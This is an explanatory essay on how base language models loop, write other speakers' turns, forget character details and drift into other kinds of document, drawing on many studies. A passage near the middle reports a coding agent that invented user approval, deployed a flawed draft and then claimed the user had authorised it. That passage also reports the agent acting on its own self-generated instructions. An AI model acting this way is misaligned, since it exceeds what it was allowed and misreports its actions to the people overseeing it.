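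When a model repeats a sentence, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that one earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of repeating it in more than 90 per cent of cases, and that each further copy raised it again. A model that behaves as a mixture of speakers would do something similar, since a document that has repeated a line four times is probably a chorus, a form or spam. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) attributed looping to repetitive training data. They found that models trained on more repetitive data loop more, and that looping dropped sharply when they blocked attention to repeated words during training.

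Training data is probably not the whole cause of repetition. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models of similar size trained on the same corpus and found that some fell into a self-repeating token and others didn't. Each model received only two tokens at a time, so the result describes a tendency of the network, not its behavior in ordinary rollouts.

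Models escape loops more easily at higher temperatures. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, tested a simple law for this on GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of base models. If the repeated token's log-probability exceeds that of the next most likely token by a gap $\Delta$, the chance of escape at each step is roughly $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. With a gap of 4, that is about 1.8 per cent at temperature 1 and 0.03 per cent at 0.5. The gap widens as the loop continues and then levels off. Escape within $N$ tokens is likely once $N e^{-\Delta/T}$ reaches about one, or when $T$ is about $\Delta/\ln N$. For a gap of 8, that temperature is 1.16 for a rollout of 1,000 tokens and 0.87 for one of 10,000.

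Raising the temperature may make the text incoherent before it breaks the loop. Farid found coherent text only in a narrow range of temperatures, and for some prompts at no temperature. Software that raised the temperature when a loop began, or rolled the text back to the loop's start, removed exact loops but produced no more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid attributes this to the loop being in the context, while these fixes act on the sampling.

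Nucleus sampling, long used to reduce repetition, can make a loop permanent. As Chen and Wang (2026) explain in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, a loop continues for another round only if every token in it is sampled again. A twenty-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.99 has an 82 per cent chance of repeating, so the loop should end after a few rounds. With a top-p of 0.9, however, nucleus sampling discards every alternative to those tokens, so the loop cannot end. Chen and Wang repeated sentences and other passages up to 200 times in the input of eleven instruction-tuned models. With a top-p of 0.9, the models had no way out of the loop during the last ten repetitions for between 71 and 100 per cent of the passages, while under pure sampling none were stuck in this way. The arithmetic applies to base models too, but those percentages may not.

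Current base models loop much more often on some tasks than on others. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi. The paper tests base models on LoopBench and on two ordinary benchmarks.

| Base model | AIME 2025 (contest maths) | SuperGPQA (question set) | LoopBench, all loops | LoopBench, repeated statements only |
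|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0.5% | 22.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.3% | 0% | 20.8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.3% | 1.5% | 15.6% | 2.1% |

Nearly all the LoopBench loops are cycles of digits. A landlady who keeps saying "Rent's Friday" belongs in the last column, where the rates are around 2 per cent or less, though the tasks are puzzles, not stories. Researchers who have base models write stories still take precautions against loops. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated stories with the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using contrastive search, a decoding method that discourages reuse, to reduce repetition and broken output. They left out GPT-2 because it couldn't write coherently often enough.

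Models loop more often in longer outputs. Kwon and Zou ran sixteen mostly post-trained models without their chat formatting, for up to 4,096 tokens, and found loops in 1.9 per cent of outputs from DeepSeek models and 10.3 per cent from Qwen models. More than 96 per cent of the loops lasted until the token limit. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), instruction-tuned models had to write 16,000 tokens at temperature 1. Under pure sampling, 41 per cent of rollouts ended in a loop, compared with 95 to 100 per cent under top-p and several similar methods. These models normally stop much sooner and would rarely produce such long text unless forced, but a person who asks a base model for an endless story is asking for something similar.

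A loop is still fragile when it starts, so a small chance difference there can determine whether the model continues the story or repeats itself for the next thousand tokens. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that, in pruned models (models with some parameters removed), replacing just two tokens where a loop began cut the share of looping outputs from 5.9 to 0.7 per cent under sampling. When the software always chose the most likely token, the share fell from 26.6 to 10.8 per cent.

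### When the first page stops counting

The words that defined a character can lose their influence because they drop out of the context window, or because later text outweighs them while they are still in it.

Early text constantly dropped out of GPT-3's context window, which held only a few pages of fiction, whereas Olmo 3's would hold a short novel. Once the first page drops out, Mrs Pell, who "had never set foot in a hospital" on page 1, could become a surgeon unless later pages have repeated the fact. Some text games therefore use memory features that keep putting such facts back into the context.

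Vera Zúñiga's experiment shows the extreme case in pretrained models. The software gave each of seventeen models only the last two tokens and always chose the most likely next one, starting from 96 random pairs. In eight of the models, at least a third of the runs ended with one token repeating forever, often a line break. With a sixteen-token window, this stopped happening in four of the six models tested. So sixteen tokens are often enough to prevent the worst collapse, though far too few to describe a character.

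In most rollouts from current models, the opening stays in the context window, so it probably loses influence more often because later text outweighs it than because it drops out. This can happen even if the model reads every word equally well. Suppose the first page makes a terse Mrs Pell a thousand times more likely than a chatty one, and each long-winded line she speaks favours the chatty one by two to one. Ten such lines cancel the first page. With an exact predictor, this would happen in at most one rollout in 500, so if it happens often, the cause must be the sampling settings or the model's own errors.

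Models may underuse old text. Duan and colleagues found that when reasoning models were caught in a loop, their attention went mostly to the very first tokens and the most recent ones, and the recent ones kept the loop going. The first tokens usually won't contain a character's description. Kang and colleagues point out that most dialogue in training data is short, so it contains few examples of people staying consistent over a long conversation, but they don't measure how fast a simulated speaker's intentions fade. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* found that accuracy fell as a model's answer text got longer, even when the share of correct earlier answers stayed the same, and that most of the fall came early. If characters fade in the same way, most of the change would happen in the first few pages.

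An experiment could separate these causes for a base model by continuing the same story from page 12 with the first page in place, with it deleted, and with it repeated just before the continuation. If deleting the page makes no difference but repeating it restores the terse Mrs Pell, the model was barely using the original description even though it was still in context.

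## Why does a base model write the other speakers' turns?

When people use a base model as a chatbot, it soon starts writing their turns too. It answers a question in character, then writes the person's next question, answers that, and carries on. This fault differs from drift, since the character stays in voice. It happens because the model was pre-trained to predict every speaker's words in interviews, plays and chat logs.

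### After the answer

Marks and colleagues describe the traditional way to get an assistant out of a base model. The developer writes the input as a dialogue, puts the user's request under a label such as "Human:" and ends with the label "Assistant:", and the model completes the Assistant's turn. Suppose the request is for a leek soup recipe, and the dialogue already contains a few earlier exchanges. The text then grows like this:

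1. The label "Assistant:" makes a reply in the Assistant's voice the likeliest text, so the model writes the recipe.
2. When the recipe is complete, a line break becomes likely, because the earlier replies ended with one.
3. At the start of the new line, the model has to predict what comes next in a document like this. It could be another paragraph from the Assistant or the end of the document, but after every earlier reply it was "Human:".
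4. After "Human:", the likeliest text is whatever a person with a soup recipe would ask, perhaps whether it freezes well. Then come a line break and "Assistant:", and the cycle starts again.

Ending the reply, writing "Human:" and then writing a question are each good predictions, because a real log of this chat would contain the user's next question. If the reply has a 1 in 4 chance of ending after each sentence, and "Human:" follows 95 per cent of the endings, about 90 per cent of outputs will contain an invented question within ten sentences.

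A base model is more certain to write the user's next turn when the prompt contains example conversations. Marks and colleagues recount that in 2021 Askell and colleagues put fourteen conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request. These conversations show the model what kind of character the Assistant is. They also show the two speakers' labels alternating, which leaves little doubt that the user's label follows a finished reply. The consistent label helps the developer, because software can easily catch a line that always begins with the same word.

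### Stop sequences

A stop sequence is a string that makes the software halt sampling when it appears in the output. A developer building a chatbot on a completion model, which simply continues text, would typically set it to "Human:". According to OpenAI's help page, the response leaves out the stop sequence, and a caller can set up to four. The model still writes the human's label, but the software discards it, shows the reply and waits for the person to type, and this pause makes the program feel like a conversation partner. When the person types something, the software adds it to the text with a fresh "Assistant:" and runs the model again.

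Posts on OpenAI's developer forum show what happened when the stop sequence was missing or wrong. They are anecdotes, mostly undated, about models that OpenAI has long since replaced. In the most detailed, *Fine-tuned model in a chatbot gives responses*, someone building a simulated patient for medical students had fine-tuned a model on about forty question-and-answer pairs from one consultation. The model answered the first question well, then usually added the doctor's next line, or sometimes two or three more lines from the patient. The poster's stop sequences had a space before each speaker label, but the labels came at the start of a line with no space before them, so the sequences never matched. Removing the space fixed the problem, although replies then ended in two blank lines, probably the line breaks the model wrote before the next label.

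The poster believed they had started from text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The unmodified text-davinci-003 gave one line and stopped. But the model name in the poster's code, which includes the date 12 March 2023, begins with "davinci", the name of OpenAI's base model. If the poster had trained the base model, forty examples had taught it how a patient talks but not to stop after one answer.

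The other posts describe the same behavior. In *How to get just one response in a completion LLM*, the prompt ended with a customer asking to cancel a subscription, and the model returned several more messages and a copy of the whole conversation. In *Fine Tuned Model Making It's Own Prompts*, the model wrote both questions and answers about witnessing and nothingness, with a row of hash marks between them.

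*I need help telling ai not to complete the users prompt* reports that adding "do not auto complete" to the prompt didn't work. A base model treats that instruction as another line of the document, which only weakly suggests that the transcript will end, and the software running the model doesn't interpret the instruction at all.

Stop sequences have limits even when they work. The match is exact, so "Human:" won't stop a model that labels the next speaker "Customer:". It will also cut off a play the user asked for if one of the characters is called Human. Four strings can't cover a forum thread with ten named posters unless all the names share a prefix.

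### What researchers do about it now

Current base models still write extra turns, and researchers still cut them off. Liu and colleagues, who studied how models represent stories, gave the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B 900 requests, each framed with "Instruction:" and "Response:". Sometimes the model finished its answer and began another turn, for example by following a story with "Response:" and an explanation of the same topic. They cut every output at the first new "Instruction:" or "Response:", which affected 14.1 per cent of the unmodified Gemma's outputs and 5.8 per cent of the unmodified Llama's. Without the cut, the extra explanation would have counted as part of the story when they scored how story-like each output was.

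Those rates are for outputs of at most 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph. If an invented turn were equally likely to begin at any token, about 70 per cent of Gemma's 1,000-token outputs and 37 per cent of Llama's would contain one. This assumption is crude, because a new turn usually begins when an answer looks finished. But the prompt showed the frame only once, with no earlier exchanges to copy, so the rates would probably be higher in a long transcript.

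Kang and colleagues use the same tendency to simulate human speakers. Their base-model prompts contain only the conversation so far and the label of the person whose turn it is, with no instructions. For chatbot logs, the label is "User:". For Reddit threads, the prompt gives the thread's title and the earlier comments with their authors' names, then the person's username as the label. The software stops generation when the model begins another speaker's label or a new thread, and trims the output to the first utterance.

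As a group, the human turns written this way closely resemble real ones. Kang and colleagues compared the two using MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two collections of text match. Base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and on two collections of chatbot logs, well above their instruction-tuned counterparts. So a reader can't rely on style to tell which questions in a transcript the model invented, although single lines can still be odd. Where a real user had asked a chatbot "What version are you", one base model wrote "How can we make you the me?"

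Developers can also train a model specifically to play the user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that this training gave better overall results when it started from base models than from an instruction-tuned one. Because real users leave, its user models have a token for ending the conversation, which a developer can block to make the conversation continue.

### What the invented speaker changes

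If the invented turn stays in the context, the model treats it like any other text. Suppose the stop sequence fails in the chat about the cancelled subscription. The Assistant asks for the subscription number. Customers in such transcripts give one, so the model writes a number, and the Assistant then confirms that it has cancelled that subscription. The model made up the number, but the transcript attributes it to the customer, so a reply that questioned it would be a worse prediction.

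A character's goals can change in the same way. If the model writes the lodger's part and has him gladly offer double rent, it would make sense for Mrs Pell to become greedier on the next page, since her tenant now has money to spare. But the person who was supposed to be playing the lodger would see the landlady change for no apparent reason.

How much an invented person reveals depends on the model. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, a simulated traveller with a private list of preferences talked to someone planning the trip. Human travellers expressed about 0.9 preferences per utterance, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and instruction-tuned models 2.8 to 6.6. When the planner opened by asking how the traveller was, the human and the base model both said they were fine. The instruction-tuned model also asked for places with outdoor seating that were COVID-friendly. An invented user from a post-trained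 model may therefore state a whole list of goals at once.

If the conversation continues, the software has to remove the invented turn both from what the person sees and from the text it sends back to the model. Otherwise, the next reply may answer a question the person can't see.

### Many voices in one thread

In a two-person chat, the next label is easy to predict because the speakers take turns. In a thread with six posters, any of them could come next, and the model has to pick a name before it writes the comment. If it samples the wrong name, one poster makes another's argument. The model then has to continue as if that poster had changed their mind, joked or made a mistake, and the two posters become a little harder to tell apart.

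Small mix-ups of this kind can add up. Suppose Una writes 90 per cent of her comments without capital letters and Victor 10 per cent of his, and that the model follows the other poster's habit in one of every ten comments it writes for either of them. Una's new comments then lack capitals 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time, and Victor's 18 per cent, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 64. If the model infers each poster's habits from the latest round of comments, the gap shrinks by a fifth every round and is 26 points after five rounds.

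The calculation depends on the older comments losing their influence. If the original comments stay in the context and the model uses them fully, they continue to make Una and Victor write differently. A low temperature has the opposite effect because it favors the most ordinary comment. Real posters also pick up each other's phrases, so some convergence would be accurate.

Kang and colleagues tested only turns from Reddit exchanges between two people, so we can't tell from their results how much this happens. A direct test would be to let a base model extend a thread for many pages, remove the names, and see whether readers can match comments to posters as well on page 12 as on page 1.

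### Chatbots trained to stop

Post-trained chatbots rely much less on detecting a speaker label in plain text to end a turn. Special tokens mark who is speaking, and training teaches the model to signal when its turn is over. The message format OpenAI described in 2024 includes a flag on each assistant message for whether the assistant is stopping and yielding control to the application. A plain transcript has no such signal, so when one speaker's turn ends, the likely next text is another speaker's label.

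In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested what models write after that signal. They had eleven post-trained models each answer a question and then continue as the user. A language model judged whether the new turn reacted to the answer, and its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human annotators. When the software always chose the most likely token, few turns reacted to the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, five of the eight Qwen3.5 models scored zero. Models often repeated the original question or kept writing as the Assistant under the user's label.

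At temperature 1, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 produced genuine follow-ups on 22 per cent of the GSM8K problems, up from none, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stayed at 0.1 per cent. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that some models can write a plausible user turn, but it is rarely their most likely output. This fits with post-training's focus on the Assistant, which does little to train the model to write the user's turns.

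The questions may partly explain the low score, because few people have anything to add after a correct answer to a maths problem. When the researchers cut off the end of the answer, genuine follow-ups became much more common, and one model wrote "Complete your answer." They also counted a new, unrelated question as a failure, although that is what comes next in a log of test questions. They tested no base models, so their results can't be compared directly with Kang and colleagues' scores.

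Speech models can answer a user who hasn't spoken. *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (2026) examines full-duplex models, which listen and talk at the same time and so have no clear hand-over between turns. When a model began talking again during the test period, it often replied to something nobody had said, with phrases such as "That's wonderful to hear!" Such replies made up 42 per cent of these turns for one model and 38 per cent for another, and sometimes the model supplied both sides of the exchange. Both figures come from versions trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, so this training doesn't reliably remove the problem. The figures are weak evidence of how often a text-only base model would do the same.

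The most troubling reports involve agents that can act on what they write. The programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes two January incidents with Anthropic's coding agent in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*. When he asked it for the five worst errors in a draft article, it listed them and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the errors, and when Dwyer asked about this, it replied that the message had been his. In the other incident, it asked whether to continue a search for cheap flights, then answered for him that he would check the remaining routes himself.

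*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collected more cases in April. In one, the agent wrote an instruction to shut down a rented graphics processor and then attributed it to the user. In another, it asked itself whether to save its progress and took its own question as approval. The cases come from users' screenshots and transcripts, with no count of sessions that went normally.

The cause is also uncertain. Dwyer first blamed the harness, the software that assembles the model's input, and suspected that it was labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. Readers then reported similar behaviour in other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT. One apparent pattern was that it happened as conversations approached the limit of the context window.

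If the harness added the wrong label, the model took it as given, as a base model does with a transcript. If the model wrote the user's turn itself, its training to stop had failed. The labels may also have been correct, and the model lost track of them in a long context. A record of the model's exact input and output tokens would distinguish these cases, but the screenshots show only what the user saw.

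## Why does a story turn into a different kind of document?

A character who has stayed consistent can still disappear from a rollout when the text stops being a story. In a story about Mrs Pell, for example, the lodger goes up to bed, and the next lines are three readers' comments, a page about boiler parts, or a set of questions for an English exam. This kind of genre shift can happen in three ways. The model may have finished one document and started an unrelated one. It may still be on the same web page, which contains more than the story. Or the opening may have belonged to another kind of document from the start, such as an exam paper, and the text has only now reached the part that makes this clear.

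After a story ends, a base model may start an unrelated document or continue with comments or exam questions. These cases look much alike in the finished text. The raw output helps a little to tell them apart, because an end-of-text token normally comes before an unrelated document but not before comments or exam questions.

### How pre-training joins documents

Developers train a model on sequences of a fixed length, but documents vary in length, so developers pack several into each sequence. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which software draws documents at random, puts an end-of-text token between them, and cuts off the last one when the sequence is full. A sequence of 2,048 tokens might hold a ghost story of 700 tokens, a product page of 300 and the first 1,046 tokens of a software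 manual, plus two end-of-text tokens.

The model has to predict the end-of-text token like any other, so it gets practice at recognising endings. It also learns what to expect after that token. The next document is picked from the corpus at random, so a ghost story doesn't help the model predict the product page that follows it, and the best prediction is the way documents tend to begin. When a document is cut off at the end of a sequence, the model learns nothing about endings from the cut, because it has no further token to predict there. But if a pipeline puts the rest of that document at the start of another sequence, the model will also see text that begins partway through a document.

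In most training pipelines, the ghost story is still in the model's input while the model predicts the product page. With this arrangement, called causal masking, the model predicts each token from everything before it in the sequence, including text from other documents. The alternative, intra-document masking, hides the other documents. It slowed training by 4 per cent in Zhao and colleagues' implementation, and open pre-training software seldom used it when they wrote their paper.

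Generation software normally stops when a base model produces the end-of-text token, so people running the model rarely see what follows a join between documents. They are more likely to see a story that stops too soon.

### Few documents are long

If every document had a 0.001 chance of ending at each token, the average document would be 1,000 tokens long, and half of all documents would end within about 700. Only $0.999^{5000}$, or 0.7 per cent, would pass 5,000 tokens. A person who wants 5,000 tokens of Mrs Pell, about a dozen pages, therefore wants a length that is rare in training, and a model that predicted document endings exactly would stop short in more than 99 rollouts out of 100. The model would also have had little training that deep into a text, because only 0.7 per cent of all training tokens would lie more than 5,000 tokens from the start of their document.

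Real corpora are less regular, but they can contain just as few long documents. For *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (2025), Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues sampled 100,000 documents from a collection of Reddit text and a collection of scientific papers, and kept those with between 2,500 and 7,500 tokens. That left 1,210 documents, or 1.2 per cent, whereas a constant 0.001 chance of ending at each token would have left about 8 per cent. Most of the discarded documents were presumably too short, though some must have been longer than 7,500 tokens.

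The chance of ending also differs between kinds of document, which helps anyone who wants a long story. Suppose 95 in 100 openings like Mrs Pell's come from short posts, which end with probability 0.002 per token, and 5 in 100 come from novels, which end with probability 0.00001. After 1,000 tokens without an ending, the probability that the document is a novel has risen from 5 to 28 per cent. After 2,000 it is 74 per cent. Most of the rollouts still running by then are novels, so the longer a rollout has run, the less likely it is to end at the next token.

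An operator can get the same result by having the software set the probability of the end-of-text token to zero. Every rollout then continues, and the model treats the length of the text as evidence that it is a novel, even though the software caused that length. A low temperature misleads the model in a similar way when it keeps clinical words out of Mrs Pell's speech. Blocking the token becomes a problem when the story reaches a natural ending and the model can't end the document.

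### Into an unrelated document

If the software lets a rollout continue past an end-of-text token, an exact predictor trained on randomly packed documents would drop Mrs Pell completely. To test whether real models disregard earlier documents, Zhao and colleagues trained small base models, with 1.3 billion parameters, from scratch. They joined two unrelated documents with an end-of-text token and measured the share of each second-document token's attention that went to the first document, which was 256 tokens long. The share fell as the second document went on, but it was still 45 to 52 per cent at the 256th token.

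That sounds like a serious failure to detect the boundary. At that point each document has 256 tokens in the input, so a model that spread its attention evenly, regardless of the boundary, would score 50 per cent.

The figure probably overstates how much the old document matters, though. Transformers often attend to the first token whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80 per cent of the attention heads (the parallel units that do the attending) in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks. In one head the paper examines in another model, Gemma 7B, the first token contributed very little to the result, so attending to it had almost no effect. In Zhao and colleagues' test the first token belongs to the unrelated document, so any attention it draws as a sink counts as distraction.

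Their other results are better evidence that the packing does harm. They tested models on documents presented one at a time and compared their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. With training sequences of 8,192 tokens, average perplexity was 9.07 for models trained on random packing with causal masking and 8.08 for models trained with intra-document masking. The gap was much wider on code, at 7.50 against 5.01. So the usual method left the models somewhat worse at predicting even a single document.

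Zhao and colleagues narrowed the gap by using a search algorithm to pick each next document for its resemblance to the last, which brought the average down to 8.29. A model trained on these sequences learns that whatever comes after an end-of-text token tends to resemble what came before. In a rollout, it should therefore be more likely to write another story about lodgings after Mrs Pell's than a page about boiler parts. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from the way they built the sequences.

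Later work is more favourable to attention between documents. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, further trained instruction-tuned models on Wikipedia articles, then on questions that the models had to answer from memory using facts from several articles. On one set of questions, Llama 3.2 3B answered 57 per cent correctly after training on one article per sequence and 68 per cent after training on six. The gain depended on letting the model attend from one article to another and on reshuffling the packs for each pass through the data.

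The two results are compatible because Prato and colleagues packed together articles from the list that belonged to a single question, so the neighbouring articles were usually worth attending to, whereas Zhao and colleagues' standard method packed unrelated documents. Packing related articles helped only up to a point. When Gemma 2 2B recalled the right article, it got the contents wrong in 16 per cent of cases after training on single articles, 11 per cent after packs of two and 47 per cent after packs of ten. None of this was measured on long fiction, and the models had all had post-training, but it does mean that how much a story affects the text after a document boundary depends on how the developer packed the data.

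After producing an end-of-text token, a model still has to write something, and it is in much the same position as a model given an empty prompt. Davydov and colleagues tested empty prompts on SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small base models whose training data is public, and measured how closely each output matched the nearest passage in that data. Text written from an empty prompt was closer to the training data than text that continued 1,000 tokens of a human document. This is probably because a prompt narrows the topic, and without one the model produces something typical of its training data. The outputs were not copies, since the resemblance generally weakened as the compared passages got longer.

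Kwon and Zou ran a larger experiment of this kind, with 256,000 samples from sixteen models. Their prompts were almost empty, such as the word "Actually," or a single punctuation mark. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, wrote about programming in 27 per cent of its outputs and mathematics in 25 per cent. Llama models wrote literature more often than anything else, though only 9 per cent of the time. DeepSeek models wrote about religion more than the others did, and Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions.

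Kwon and Zou removed the chat formatting, but they tested only instruct, reasoning and hybrid models, so their results don't show what base models write when left alone. GPT-OSS's tendency to write competition-style programming problems, for example, may come from its post-training as much as from any corpus of web text. The more general point that different models have different default documents does carry over to base models, so the same story, continued past its end, would probably turn into different things in different models.

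### Further down the same page

A web page that contains a story usually contains other text as well, such as a title, tags, a note from the author, comments and links to more stories. If the developer's clean-up leaves this text in, it forms one document with the story, and the end-of-text token comes after all of it. The document then changes subject where the story ends.

Suppose that after the story's last line the model gives a probability of 60 per cent to the end-of-text token, 20 to a comment, 12 to an author's note and 8 to a new chapter. With ordinary settings, most rollouts stop there. If the operator blocks the end-of-text token to get a longer story, the software rescales the remaining probabilities. The chance of a comment rises from 20 to 50 per cent, of an author's note from 12 to 30, and of a new chapter from 8 to 20.

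A rollout is also unlikely to leave a comment thread. Comments usually follow other comments, and few pages return to the story afterwards, so once a reader has written "loved the landlady", the most likely next text is another reader's comment. Mrs Pell then appears only as someone the commenters discuss. As with changes of speaker, this shift from story to comments isn't a model error if the pages in the corpus do the same, and a model trained on a corpus without comments would rarely make it.

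There is little evidence of how often base models turn a story into a different kind of document. One output that Kwon and Zou print is close to an author's note. It invites readers to follow the author on social media for insights into the writing process, gives placeholder account names, and ends with "Thank you for reading!" Another, from a Llama model, repeats invitations to follow a site on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, like the text at the bottom of a web page. Both outputs come from post-trained models, and Kwon and Zou chose them as examples of repetition loops. They therefore show that models reproduce the text surrounding a web page's main content, but not how often a story leads to it. Measuring the frequency in base models would require continuing a few hundred story openings well past their first endings and having readers mark the first line that no longer belongs to each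 story.

### The opening as part of another file

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a user's turn. Instead of a poem, the model wrote the end of a Jupyter notebook, a file format in which programmers keep code and notes together. It closed a quotation mark and a series of brackets, then wrote the notebook's settings, which named Python 3 as the programming language and gave a plausible version number.

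The punctuation shows what kind of file the model was continuing. The prompt had no opening quotation mark, but the continuation closed one. This makes sense if the sentence was the last thing in the notebook's last cell, probably in a line of code that stores a programmer's request to a chatbot. So the model continued a file whose earlier part nobody had written.

This is a reasonable guess, because the sentence is much more likely to appear in chat logs, lists of sample prompts, and code that calls a language model than at the start of a web page that goes on to supply the poem. Putting a user label before the sentence and an assistant label after it, roughly as chat formatting does, would have ruled out most of these possibilities. Kwon and Zou saw the same dependence on format. When they put prompts such as "Let's think step by step" into the standard chat template, models often produced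 replies asking what the user wanted to think about, whereas the same prompts without the template led to many kinds of documents.

The opening words also affect the topic. In Kwon and Zou's samples, openings like "This paper discusses" led to medicine and biology more often than the other prompts did, while conversational openings and bare punctuation led mostly to mathematics and programming.

A page of fiction is less ambiguous than a sentence about cats, but it can still be part of another kind of document. Mrs Pell's first page might be a reading-comprehension passage, a sample attached to a query to a literary agent, or an entry in a dataset of short stories. Small clues, such as line numbers or a title followed by a word count, make these more likely. Few exam papers reprint ten pages of a story, so each further page makes an exam less likely, and this sort of shift should come early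 if it comes at all. A shift to reader comments can happen whenever the story seems to be over.

Claude Opus 4.6 is a post-trained model, and the notebook is a single example. Marks and colleagues say that in their experience post-trained models write much like base models when there is no dialogue, but they report two exceptions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the user described two tasks, a probability puzzle and a request for help with a mass poisoning, and a coin toss to decide between them. When the model continued the user's sentence with the result, it chose the puzzle's side 88 per cent of the time and the other side 1 per cent. Its base model typically stayed near even odds across fifty such set-ups. In the other, a plain document began as instructions for producing anthrax, and the model changed the subject every time. A genre shift in a post-trained model may therefore have a cause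 that no base model shares, even when the text contains no chat.

### Components that keep a story a story

If a model's next line depends on whether the text so far is a story, the network must represent that somewhere. Liu and colleagues looked for this representation in three base models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They defined narrativity as the average of three scores from 1 to 5: agency (people or similar beings who act and feel), event sequencing (a clear order of events) and world building (a setting the reader can imagine).

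Researchers ran 13,530 short texts through each model and picked out the components whose activity rose with how story-like the text was. The most informative were features, which are patterns of activity that a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the model. In Llama they found 1,211 such features, about 0.1% of the total. They switched these off and measured how much worse the model became at predicting 394 other texts, which people had scored for how story-like they were. The more story-like the text, the more the model's predictions worsened, with a correlation of 0.84. Switching off the same number of random features gave a correlation of 0.04.

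To test how the narrative features affect writing, Liu and colleagues asked Gemma and Llama for stories and explanations on the same ninety topics and had other language models score the results. Switching off all the narrative features made both models' outputs less story-like. The features tied most closely to agency had the largest effect of any subset. The table compares ordinary stories, stories written with the agency features off, and ordinary explanations. The middle column is the average score for ordinary stories minus the drop that Liu and colleagues report.

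| Base model and score (1 to 5) | Story | Story, agency features off | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, agency | 4.05 | 1.67 | 1.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, event sequencing | 3.27 | 1.25 | 1.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, world building | 3.28 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B, agency | 3.80 | 1.32 | 2.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, event sequencing | 3.15 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| Gemma 2 2B, world building | 3.13 | 1.53 | 2.24 |

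When the agency features are turned off, Llama's "stories" score about the same as its explanations. For example, when asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact model wrote about a rider who swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls off. With the agency features off, it wrote that repairing a bicycle "is a task that requires patience" and set out the first step. With the event features off instead, it still wrote about a boy called John who had a flat tyre and wanted to go to the park, but not much happened to him.

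Gemma's scores fell well below those of its explanations, which suggests that some of the loss is general damage. Switching off as many random features as there were in the whole narrative set also lowered each of Gemma's scores by about 0.4 points, compared with 0.1 or less for Llama. The three groups of features were not cleanly separate either. Removing the agency features hurt event sequencing more than removing the event features did, so these models' handling of stories seems to depend heavily on the presence of a character. In a long rollout, if Mrs Pell and the lodger drop out of the action and the text fills with description of the house, the next paragraph may be closer to an estate agent's listing than to a scene.

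That last step is a guess, because Liu and colleagues forced the change by switching features off and did not observe a story losing its characters on its own. Part of what marks a text as a story for these models may also be its punctuation and sentence endings, since automatic descriptions of several of the strongest features mention only those. A direct check would be to record the activity of the narrative features while a base model writes several thousand tokens of one story. If the activity falls gradually before the first comment or explanation appears, the text was already drifting away from the story genre, and if it drops only afterwards, a single sampled line caused the change.

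## How do narrators and characters lose their voice, knowledge and goals within one story?

Even when a rollout stays a story to the end, its narrator and characters can become inconsistent. Over forty pages of the lodger's account of Mrs Pell, someone else may start narrating, Mrs Pell may mention something that only the reader has been told, and the lodger's reason for taking the room may disappear from the story. To count such failures, we need a way to distinguish them from an author's deliberate choices.

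### A test for legitimate change

Readers can usually tell development from drift by checking whether the text gives a cause for the change and whether the later pages present the character's earlier self as past. If Mrs Pell becomes talkative on page 12 because a letter has come from her son, and the lodger remarks that he never heard her say so much, she has developed. If everyone instead behaves as though she was always talkative, she has drifted.

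A base model gives a probability for any line, so a researcher can test whether the letter caused the talkative speech by deleting the letter from the context and measuring the speech's probability again. If the probability drops, the letter contributed to the speech. If it hardly changes, the speech had another cause.

The test works poorly on twists, because the story may not explain a change until thirty pages later. A change on page 12 that is explained on page 42 fails the test until then. If the rollout stops on page 20, a reader can't tell whether an explanation would have come.

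### Person, tense and viewpoint

"I heard her on the stairs and put out the lamp. She stops outside my door, and the lodger holds his breath." This example shifts from past to present tense, then from first to third person. Writers may switch to the present tense to make a moment vivid, but they normally keep the same narrator, and nothing here explains why "I" has become "the lodger".

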